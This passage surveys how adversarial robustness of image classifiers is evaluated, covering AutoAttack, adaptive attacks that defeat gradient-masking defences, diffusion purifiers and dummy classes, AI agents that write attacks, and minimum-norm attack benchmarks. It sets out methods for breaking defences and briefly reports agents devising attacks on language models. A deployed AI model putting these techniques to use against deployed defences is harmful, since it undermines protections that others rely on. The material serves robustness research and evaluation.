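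These images have no ImageNet labels, so the test counts an attack as successful if it changes the network's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. By this measure, the robustness of five leading ImageNet networks fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test images to below 19% on CC1M. PMA reduced robustness by 3.56 to 11.86 percentage points more than PGD with cross-entropy did.

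The number of images can't be the main cause of the fall, although Xie and colleagues describe it as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. AutoAttack would have taken months on the full set, so they ran it on a random 10,000 images, where it left accuracy between 16.30% and 17.58%. A sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so it would have been large enough to reveal a 40-point drop.

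The more likely cause is that many web pictures show things that belong to none of ImageNet's thousand classes, so the network's original prediction may be little more than a guess that a small change can reverse. The test shows that robustness measured on ImageNet doesn't carry over to arbitrary pictures. It also gives another check on PMA, which was weaker than AutoAttack on these images, leaving accuracy 0.10 to 0.76 points higher.

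### Intermediate layers and misleading gradients

GAMA, alternating losses and PMA were tested mostly on ordinary adversarially trained networks, where PGD was already within a few points of the best attack. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) also tested many of the defences whose robustness PGD badly overestimates.

LAFEAT attacks a network partly through its intermediate layers:

1. Freeze the network and train a small linear classifier on the features from each block of layers.
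2. Choose one block, usually the last but one.
3. Divide the logits of both the small classifier and the full network by their own margins, so that the scale of the logits has no effect.
4. Run PGD on the cross-entropy of a weighted average of the two.
5. If the small classifier gives a wrong answer while the full network is still right, put all the weight on the full network.

The attack repeats this with several weights, first untargeted and then targeting each wrong class. With six weights, one untargeted and nine targeted runs per weight, and 100 steps per run, it needs $6 \times 10 \times 100 = 6{,}000$ gradient computations for an image on which no run succeeds.

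The idea came from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues attacked only the small classifier on one block, not the network's real output. The resulting images often fooled the full network too, even when its defence had resisted PGD. A defence can flatten the loss at the output without making the earlier features equally stable.

| Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 | PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT, 6,000 steps | LAFEAT, 100,000 steps |
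|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.98% | 52.94% |
| Adversarial training | 52.32% | 49.21% | 49.11% | 49.09% |
| Sense | 59.93% | 34.22% | 33.39% | 33.33% |
| Feature Scattering | 69.01% | 36.64% | 36.02% | 35.94% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.13% | 36.45% | 35.24% | 35.14% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% | 11.09% |

LAFEAT beat AutoAttack by 0.06 to 0.16 points on 12 fairly standard networks and by 0.22 to 2.26 points on the other eight, including the last four in the table. On Adversarial Interpolation, its result was also 1.3 points below MDE's.

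It is harder to say whether the gain would remain if both attacks used equal computation. Yu and colleagues count 6,000 forward passes for LAFEAT and 8,300 for AutoAttack, but LAFEAT uses about three times as many gradient computations because each of its steps also needs a backward pass. LAFEAT compares better with untargeted Auto-PGD. On TRADES, it needed only 15 steps to beat ten 100-step runs of Auto-PGD with DLR, and on Atzmon and colleagues' network it needed four.

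Yu and colleagues also tested every combination of LAFEAT's four main parts (intermediate layers, the rescaled loss, shrinking steps and multiple targets) on 14 defences. The full attack beat AutoAttack on all 14. It beat AutoAttack on nine without intermediate layers and on eight without multiple targets. The drop to nine overstates the value of the layers, because removing them also removes the search over weights and therefore most of the runs.

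## Defences that a fixed ensemble misjudges

On most robust networks, the attacks in the last section improved on AutoAttack by a fraction of a point. On some other defences, AutoAttack is wrong by 30, 50 or even 70 points, and running the same attacks for longer often would not reveal the error. Finding these errors usually takes an adaptive attack, which is designed around how a particular defence works.

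In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences from then-recent machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, although the paper describes at least three defences that had no such test. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They mostly simplified the designers' attacks and chose losses that matched what each defence computed.

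### Losses and targets chosen for one defence

One of the thirteen defences adds a detector for each class to an ordinary classifier. If the classifier predicts class $i$, detector $i$ checks the image and may reject it. The designers had attacked the classifier and all the detectors at once, which is much harder than necessary, because only the detector for the predicted class matters. Tramèr and colleagues used a multi-targeted attack that, for each wrong class $t$, raised the classifier's score for $t$ together with the score from detector $t$, then kept the best target. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%. The standard MultiTargeted attack would have ignored the detectors.

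Another defence has no ordinary logits. Its network turns an image into a feature vector $g(x)$ and picks the class whose fixed centre $\mu_i$ is nearest. The designers used the negative distances as logits and attacked with cross-entropy. The largest of these logits was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so softmax was saturated. Dividing the logits by a constant, which had broken defensive distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then minimized

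$$\lVert g(x) - \mu_t \rVert_2^2$$

for each wrong class $t$ in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5%. They left it as an exercise for the reader whether the ordinary margin loss would have worked too. It might have, since AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a network by Pang and colleagues that appears to use the same defence to zero.

A third defence combines many two-way classifiers, with a different pattern of answers for each class. Its designers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure can't be right, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same shade of grey. Their code applied a sigmoid, two logarithms and a softmax in succession, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and used a margin loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then tried nine targets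 with five restarts each and counted a success at any step, which brought it below 5%, but they do not report how much the targets alone contributed.

AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the adaptive attacks succeeded completely. One was evidently Xiao and colleagues' defence, which keeps only the largest values in each layer. AutoAttack left their network with 18.50% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps in the network's output by estimating each gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image. After 100 steps of this attack, an adversarially trained network of this kind had 0.16% accuracy. The attack takes about two million evaluations per image, compared with 5,000 for Square Attack.

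Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can judge every defence correctly. They suggest that, for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. AutoAttack depends on a few assumptions that a defence can break, even by accident. Its gradient attacks need gradients that lead towards misclassification. Square Attack does not need gradients, but it needs scores that are stable enough to compare. All four attacks need a loss that rises as the complete defence comes closer to a mistake.

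### A front end that hides the gradient

The first two assumptions both fail for a defence described in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024). The defence places a small denoising network, the front end, before an existing classifier, the backbone. The front end consists of ordinary convolutional layers and a skip connection, which carries the input around those layers and combines it with their output. Every part is differentiable, and skip connections normally help gradients to flow.

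Boytsov and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only the front end on attacked images, for at most one epoch and at a learning rate of around one millionth. The combined model kept its accuracy on unmodified images and seemed very robust to gradient attacks. This happened with every backbone they tried, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

They show that the cause is gradient masking but not exactly how it arises. One possibility is that the front end barely changes the image but changes its slopes a great deal. Write the front end as $f(x) = x + r(x)$, where $r$ is a small correction, and the backbone as $h$. The attacker's gradient is then

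$$\nabla_x L(h(f(x))) = \left(I + J_r(x)\right)^{\top} \nabla_z L(h(z))\Big|_{z=f(x)}$$

where $J_r$ contains the slopes of $r$. Suppose that the input is one number and $r(x) = 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$. The correction never exceeds 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual budget. But it multiplies the gradient by $1 + 10\cos(10{,}000x)$, which is negative for nearly half of all inputs, and PGD then steps the wrong way. Training could easily favour something like this. The front end has little chance to repair the backbone's weaknesses in one slow epoch, but it can lower the training loss by making the training attack fail.

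Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults, and their results are consistent with this account. They found no infinite or undefined gradients, and only 10–30% of the values were small. But the most extreme gradients tended to be 10 to 100 times larger than in a model without a front end.

A gradient-free attack can still break such a model, so they added randomness. Their randomized ensemble holds three models and picks one at random for every prediction or gradient computation. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 separate the two effects:

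| Accuracy left | PGD | Square Attack | PGD, front end bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 0% | 1% | – |
| One model with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three ordinary models | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random choice of three models with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD, and the randomness stops Square Attack. Square Attack decides which changes to keep by comparing losses, but here the loss also changes whenever the defence draws a different model. If one draw happens to give a high loss, the attack may go on rejecting useful changes because their losses are lower.

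Averaging might help, as in the version of Square Attack that Croce and Hein used on randomized classifiers. But AutoAttack's randomized mode contains only gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack themselves, apparently without averaging, so their results may understate what a gradient-free attack can do.

The front end hardly changes the image, so they bypassed it by taking gradients from the backbone alone or by attacking the backbone and transferring the result to the complete model. Both methods require knowing how the defence is built.

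The largest error came from backbones that had already had adversarial training with a budget of $2/255$. The attacks below used $8/255$ on 500 CIFAR-10 images:

| Accuracy left | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Square Attack added | 41.0 ± 4.3% | 90.8 ± 2.5% |
| Attack transferred from the backbone | 15.2 ± 3.2% | 18.2 ± 3.6% |

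AutoAttack overestimated the randomized ensemble's accuracy by at least 72 points. The paper calls these 99% confidence intervals, but their widths match 95% intervals for a sample of 500. At 99%, the two main figures would have margins of error of about 3.3 and 4.4 points, which are too small to matter for a gap this large.

Randomness alone did not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built randomized ensembles from three different architectures without front ends. Ordinary PGD left these ensembles with about 65% accuracy, while AutoAttack with averaged gradients left them with 29% to 47%, slightly below the individual models' average accuracy under PGD. Averaging works when the individual gradients are informative, which they were not in the models with front ends.

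### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that also combines randomness with a step that obstructs gradients. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and feeds them to one network. Small classifiers then read the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their logits:

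1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits.
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores in all layers.
3. Give each class its third-highest score across the layers.

The rule prevents one fooled layer from determining the prediction. It also takes each class's final score from a single layer's ranking, and a small change to the image can switch which layer it uses.

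The defence seemed promising because it was accurate on unmodified images and needed no adversarial training. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could recognize, such as features of the target class, which often happens with robust networks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the official code and attacked 100 test images:

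| Accuracy left | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| CrossMax replaced by an average during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Margin loss, with more steps and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

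Each row from the fourth to the sixth adds to the one before. After the switch to PGD, the largest single drop on both data sets came from attacking a version without CrossMax and transferring the images to the real defence. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy by 21 points. The sample is small, but sampling error of a few points can't explain a fall from 62% to 11%.

A simple test would have shown earlier that the evaluation was weak. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's final layer so that every image had a known adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one for only 60% of the images. They also point out that recognizable perturbations do not prove robustness, since an earlier defence also produced them but did poorly under adaptive attacks.

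The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had exceeded its budget. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the $8/255$ limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach $160/255$. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack, and the table shows the new results. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

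Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the defence, but called the figure preliminary. This doesn't conflict with the corrected 13.6%, because both the models and the attacks differ. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what an image shows. A lecture audience agreed with the model's wrong answers on two attacked images, but this is weak evidence because there were so few images and the list of possible answers was short.

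### Purifiers that redraw the image

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, in the hope of removing the attack as well. AutoAttack left DiffPure, the best-known version, with 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but that test only estimated the gradients. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a later evaluation lowered the accuracy to 46.84% by using PGD with exact gradients through the whole purifier and averaging over its random choices.

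Accuracy fell further, to 16.8%, when the attacker also controlled the randomness. A real attacker may not know which random numbers the defence will draw, so this figure may not reflect accuracy under a realistic attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which introduced the test, concludes that these purifiers mostly evade attacks through randomness and do little to remove the perturbation.

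The trick that bypassed Boytsov and colleagues' front end does not carry over to diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that computing gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged works well for blurring and JPEG compression, which change the image little. Diffusion purifiers alter even unmodified images considerably, so these gradients no longer match what the purifier does. An attack adapted to one front end can therefore be a poor test of another.

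Some front-end defences still work when the attack is adapted to them. *Keep It Real* compares defences that compress and reconstruct the image. One of them, Hyperprior, held up only against attacks that used its own gradients and failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used substitute gradients. Two models that produce more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. At the larger budget of $16/255$, however, a substitute gradient sometimes worked better than the real one on a realistic model, which suggests that its gradients are also partly masked.

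### Dummy classes and the wrong objective

AutoAttack can also fail against deterministic defences, such as those that use dummy classes. These defences double the number of classes from $K$ to $2K$ by pairing each real class $y$ with a dummy class $y+K$. Training steers attacked images of class $y$ towards class $y+K$. If the network predicts $y+K$, the defence reports $y$, so the answer is still right.

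Suppose that the true class has a logit of 5, its dummy partner 3 and the best other class 1. The ordinary margin loss treats the partner as a wrong class, so it equals $3 - 5 = -2$. If the attack raises the partner's logit to 6, the loss becomes $+1$, which would normally mean success. The defence still gives the right answer. The quantity that the attacker needs to make positive is

$$\max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i - \max(z_y, z_{y+K})$$

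and it has fallen from $-4$ to $-5$. Targeting a real class doesn't fully solve the problem, because $z_t - z_y$ can be positive while the dummy logit is higher than both.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, lower the true class and its partner together, giving more weight to whichever has the higher logit. A second version adds targets:

| Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 | PGD, cross-entropy | Margin attack | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA with targets, 1,000 steps |
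|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy classes with standard adversarial training | 62.71% | 73.03% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| Dummy classes with MART | 57.81% | 58.23% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Dummy classes with Consistency-AT | 63.80% | 74.90% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

On the first and third networks, the margin attack was about 10 points weaker than cross-entropy. This fits the example, since the margin loss concentrates on the highest "wrong" logit and cross-entropy also raises the others. Most of the improvement came from correcting the objective. Using targets and ten times as many steps added less than 3 points.

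A simpler remedy might be to merge each pair of logits by taking the higher of the two, which would give AutoAttack an ordinary $K$-class problem. Yu and colleagues tried something similar by making DAWA work almost entirely on the higher logit of the pair. That version was weaker than their smoother weighting, but they don't report testing AutoAttack on merged logits.

### What a fixed test is still for

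Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and they fixed its settings so that the result would not depend on the evaluator's skill. Experts in adaptive attacks made a mistake in the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", which supports their reason for fixing the settings.

A fixed test also makes results comparable. If experts spend a week attacking one defence and an afternoon attacking another, the resulting accuracies reflect the attackers' effort as much as the defences' robustness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a purification defence, therefore uses AutoAttack for comparisons with adversarial training. To measure purification itself, it relies on 200-step PGD with averaged gradients, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of purification.

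Tramèr and colleagues accept standard attacks as a sanity check and suggest moving the results to an appendix. The two positions are compatible if designers treat a good AutoAttack result as a prerequisite for the real evaluation rather than as the final result.

RobustBench's entry rules and its Square Attack warning avoid many of the failures above. The warning would have flagged the single model with a front end, where Square Attack lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 41.0%, though the adaptive attack lowered it much further, to 15.2%. Networks with dummy classes are harder to screen out because they can fall outside all three of RobustBench's exclusions.

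Adversarial training is the main empirical defence that has survived adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as robust in practice, though it scales poorly and lowers accuracy on clean inputs. A fixed ensemble is therefore most reliable on plain adversarially trained networks and less reliable on defences that add an unfamiliar component.

### AI agents as adaptive attackers

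Adaptive attacks take expert time. An AI agent might save that time by reading a defence's code and writing the attack itself. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if its attack cut a defence's accuracy to less than half its normal value.

The best agent on the published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51, or 21%. On the course exercises, an agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 18 of 24, or 75%. Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four stages, which show where the Claude 3.7 agent got stuck:

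| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful PGD attack | 11 |

Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. Other failures involved gradients. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for an attack. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Giving the agent the paper that had already broken a defence did not help much.

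These scores are for models from early 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do, though no newer results on the benchmark seem to have appeared. Agents have since made progress on the related task of devising attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), their attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining known ideas. The paper proposes that any new defence should at least be tested against such agents.

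## 2025–2026: Measuring how close an ensemble comes to the worst case

AutoAttack produces one robust accuracy for one perturbation budget and does not estimate how much lower a better search would have pushed it. Two related projects have tried to measure that gap. Instead of fixing the budget, both look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image.

### From one budget to a curve

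Let $d^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong on image $x$, or zero if it is wrong already. The true robust accuracy at any budget is then

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[d^*(x_n) > \epsilon\right]$$

PGD measures one point on this curve, while a minimum-norm attack such as FAB estimates the whole curve in one run. Croce and Hein built FAB because methods that compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example don't scale to large networks. An attack can only overestimate this distance, so the measured curve never lies below the true one. To combine several attacks, an evaluator keeps the shortest distance that any of them found for each image.

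Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting the whole curve instead of single points. The reason is that curves can cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked small published CIFAR-10 networks at three $\ell_\infty$ budgets:

| Accuracy left | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
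|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four at the smallest budget and the worst at the largest. Yet Risse and colleagues found that 12 of the 22 robustness papers they surveyed from three conferences reported only one budget.

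In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of more recent defences also depends on the budget. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets. In the $\ell_2$ norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. In $\ell_\infty$, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Some movement is unavoidable, because the ranking at a tiny budget is close to a ranking by ordinary accuracy. They found only one $\ell_\infty$ pair that changed order beyond the standard budget. At $4/255$, an ImageNet network by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues led one by Chen and Lee by about nine points, but the Rodríguez-Muñoz network fell behind at larger budgets.

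Their alternative is to rank defences by the area under the whole curve, as a share of the area that the best defence for each image would give. On CIFAR-10 in $\ell_\infty$, this puts a 2021 network by Gowal and others first, although two other networks are about one point more accurate at $8/255$. Ranking by area avoids choosing a budget, but it means choosing to give small changes the same weight as changes large enough to alter what a picture shows.

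### An index of how good an attack is

The same kind of area can be used to score attacks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine networks. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. To measure a distance with a fixed-budget attack, they ran it at a series of budgets, doubling the budget after a failure and halving it after a success, and then narrowed the range.

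They then built the curve of an ideal attack, called $a^*$, from the shortest distance that any attack had found for each image. *Adversarial Frontiers* calls this curve the attack frontier. If $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, $\rho$ is the network's ordinary accuracy and $A_a$ is the area under attack $a$'s curve up to $\epsilon_0$, the attack's optimality index is

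$$\text{index}(a) = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{a^*}}$$

An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ scores zero.

An image counts as robust at every budget below its distance, so the area is just the average distance, with anything above $\epsilon_0$ cut down to $\epsilon_0$. Suppose that two attacks find these distances on five images that the network originally gets right:

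| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Attack B | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Frontier | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The frontier reaches zero at 10. The average distances, capped at 10, are 6.2 for A, 6.4 for B and 5.8 for the frontier. Attack A therefore scores $(10 - 6.2)/(10 - 5.8)$, or 90%, and B scores 86%.

Now suppose that image 5 is much harder and both attacks need a change of 30. With everything else the same, A's score rises to 98% and B's to 97%, because the range of budgets is now three times as wide. A few very robust images can push every attack's index towards 100%. A real difference between two attacks may therefore appear as only 98% versus 99%, and the distance left to 100% is more informative than the score.

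On CIFAR-10 in $\ell_\infty$, the two best attacks were the targeted version of Auto-PGD, at 97.6%, and the untargeted version, at 97.5%. No attack averaged 100% in any norm, which is an argument for combining several.

The implementation sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. One library's version of Auto-PGD scored about 26% in the $\ell_1$ norm on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.9% for the original. The library's version defaulted to five random starts instead of one, so it ran out of queries before trying smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet in $\ell_\infty$, the original scored 39.1% and another library's version 97%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used the cross-entropy loss and the other version used DLR. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the original did very well on CIFAR-10.

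### Buying the largest gain per query

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time and gives each the same number of queries. Scionis and colleagues use its index to build ensembles, with a greedy rule much like the one in AutoAE, the 2022 automatically built ensemble. AutoAE's rule counted the images fooled at one perturbation budget, whereas the new rule measures progress towards the frontier over the whole curve.

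The pool contains seven minimum-norm solvers, though not every solver handles every norm. One is new. It adapts Auto-PGD by changing the budget during the run, shrinking it after each success and expanding it otherwise, so that a single run can replace the series of runs in AttackBench. It comes in two versions, with cross-entropy and with DLR. Each solver has up to three kinds of run:

- one ordinary untargeted run
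- runs aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes
- five random restarts, for the solvers that support them

A full run takes 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. In $\ell_\infty$, the complete set of full runs would take 60,000 queries per image, and this set defines the frontier.

The search starts with an empty ensemble. At each step, it either starts a new run or extends an existing one, in units of 100 queries. As in AutoAE, it picks the option with the largest gain per unit of computation, here the rise in the average index over the training models divided by the number of added queries. It stops when the query budget is used up or no option raises the average index. Scionis and colleagues saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can begin with the smallest and continue later.

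They built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model. The average index for the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points. This is a fairly mild test of generalization, because nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same paper or code repository as a training model.

### Results at 12,000 queries

The table covers the 13 held-out models. The standard budgets on CIFAR-10 are 12 in $\ell_1$ (the sum of all the changes), 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and $8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$. On ImageNet they are 40, 3 and $4/255$.

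| | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average index, AutoAttack | 97.83% | 97.14% | 99.23% |
| Average index, greedy ensemble | 98.94% | 99.56% | 99.57% |
| Models where the ensemble's index is at least equal | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Models where it is at least as strong at the standard budget | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average drop in accuracy compared with AutoAttack, standard budget | 0.6 points | 1.5 points | −0.2 points |

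The ensemble closed about half of AutoAttack's gap to the frontier in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, and about 85% of it in $\ell_2$, as measured by the index. The comparison may be slightly unfair to AutoAttack. It does not produce distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. These lines lie above the true curve wherever it flattens as it falls, which makes the attack look weaker than it was.

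The accuracies at the standard budget don't have this problem, and they confirm the gain in $\ell_2$. In that norm, the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models, even with 4,000 queries. The largest differences were on ImageNet. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' network to 20.3%, while the 12,000-query ensemble reduced it to 15.5%.

But 12 of the 13 held-out models had been trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes, and the other to resist changes to a few pixels, so the $\ell_2$ results come from attacking these networks in a norm they were not trained to resist. The four networks trained only for $\ell_2$ were all in the group used to build the ensembles. On three of them, the 12,000-query ensemble tied with AutoAttack at the standard budget, and on the fourth it was one image behind. AutoAttack was therefore about as good as the ensemble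 when networks were attacked in the norm they were trained for, which is the usual leaderboard test.

In $\ell_\infty$, the ensemble was slightly weaker than AutoAttack at the standard budget. It succeeded on two more images for one held-out model, tied on four models and succeeded on fewer images for eight, by up to nine out of 1,000. It can have the better index and still be weaker at this budget because the search rewarded progress at every budget, while AutoAttack targets only one.

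AutoAttack also needs fewer queries to test a single perturbation budget. Because it drops an image after the first success, it used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on average, depending on the model and norm. A minimum-norm ensemble has to continue after a success, because a smaller change might also work. The ensemble needs fewer queries when the evaluator wants a curve across many budgets, since AutoAttack needs a separate run for each point.

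### Where the queries went

The search could choose freely between targeting another class and restarting from another point, so the composition of the ensembles is a test of multi-targeted attacks. There is no AutoAttack baseline for $\ell_0$, which counts how many values change, but the search worked the same way.

| Queries at 12,000 | First untargeted runs | Restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
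| $\ell_0$ | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| $\ell_1$ | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| $\ell_2$ | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

With 4,000 queries, the search included no targeted runs in any norm. It added different solvers and restarts first, and in $\ell_0$ and $\ell_2$ it added targets later. In $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, it used more than 70% of the final budget for restarts.

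The local linearity argument doesn't predict this pattern. It applies equally to $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, whose budgets are all convex sets, but not to $\ell_0$, whose budget is not convex. Targets received the most queries under $\ell_0$.

Some of the pattern comes from the rules of the search. In $\ell_2$, 2,000 of the 4,700 targeted queries went to a solver called ALMA, which doesn't support restarts, so the search could only strengthen it by adding targets. Another rule, which didn't apply to restarts, worked against targets. A run aimed at one wrong class could not receive more queries than a run aimed at a higher-ranked one. If the third-ranked class was the easy one, the search had to spend at least as many queries on each of the first two.

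The near absence of targets in $\ell_\infty$ is harder to reconcile with earlier results. In Croce and Hein's fixed-budget tests, targeted DLR nearly always beat untargeted DLR outside MNIST. The difference may arise because a minimum-norm search spends much of its time close to a decision boundary. The highest-scoring wrong class there is usually the one just across the boundary, so naming a target changes little. AttackBench's near tie between targeted and untargeted Auto-PGD fits this explanation.

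However, AutoAttack aims 18 of its 19 gradient runs at particular classes, and it beat the ensemble at the standard budget on most of the held-out models in $\ell_\infty$. Targets may still be worth using when only one budget matters. Testing this would require replacing some restarts of the ensemble's own solvers with targeted runs and comparing the results at $8/255$.

A complete sweep over targets seems a poor first choice for an evaluator who wants the whole curve. It takes nine full runs, or 9,000 queries, for a single solver, and at small budgets the search always found a better use for those queries. The results support starting with several different untargeted solvers, then adding restarts, and then adding targets if queries remain.

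### What the frontier can miss

The index measures the distance to the best result in the pool, which may itself be far from the worst case. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) show that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a very common type, so no known method can compute the true distances quickly in every case.

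Exact distances could still be computed for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and the shortest distance found by a pool of seven attacks was too long by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. If every distance were 4.65% too long, the true accuracy at a budget of $8/255$ would equal the measured accuracy at about $8.4/255$. The error is small, but these networks are much simpler than the ones on the leaderboards.

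The error can be far larger if a defence misleads every attack in the pool. One network in AttackBench, which uses Xiao and colleagues' defence, may do this. In $\ell_\infty$, the two strongest implementations of FAB scored below 1% on it because they fooled the network on nearly every image, but only with very large changes. Auto-PGD scored 93% to 96%, but every attack in the comparison followed gradients. Square Attack and an adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues had both done much better than Auto-PGD against this kind of defence. A score of 96% may therefore mean only that Auto-PGD was nearly as good as other attacks with the same weakness.

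The pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* also lacks a gradient-free attack, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't properly test defences that obscure their gradients. Adding such an attack would be simple in principle, because the method needs only a distance for each image. Tests on their 30 models would not have revealed the problem, since nearly all are adversarially trained networks of a kind that gradient attacks already work well on.

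This also limits a shortcut they recommend. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so they argue that if a new defence already falls below an established one after 4,000 queries, the evaluator can reject it without running the other 8,000. This reliably predicts the benchmark's final ranking, but the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound. If its gradients are misleading for all the solvers, its curve will stay too high at any number of queries, and the evaluator may reject a defence that is more robust.
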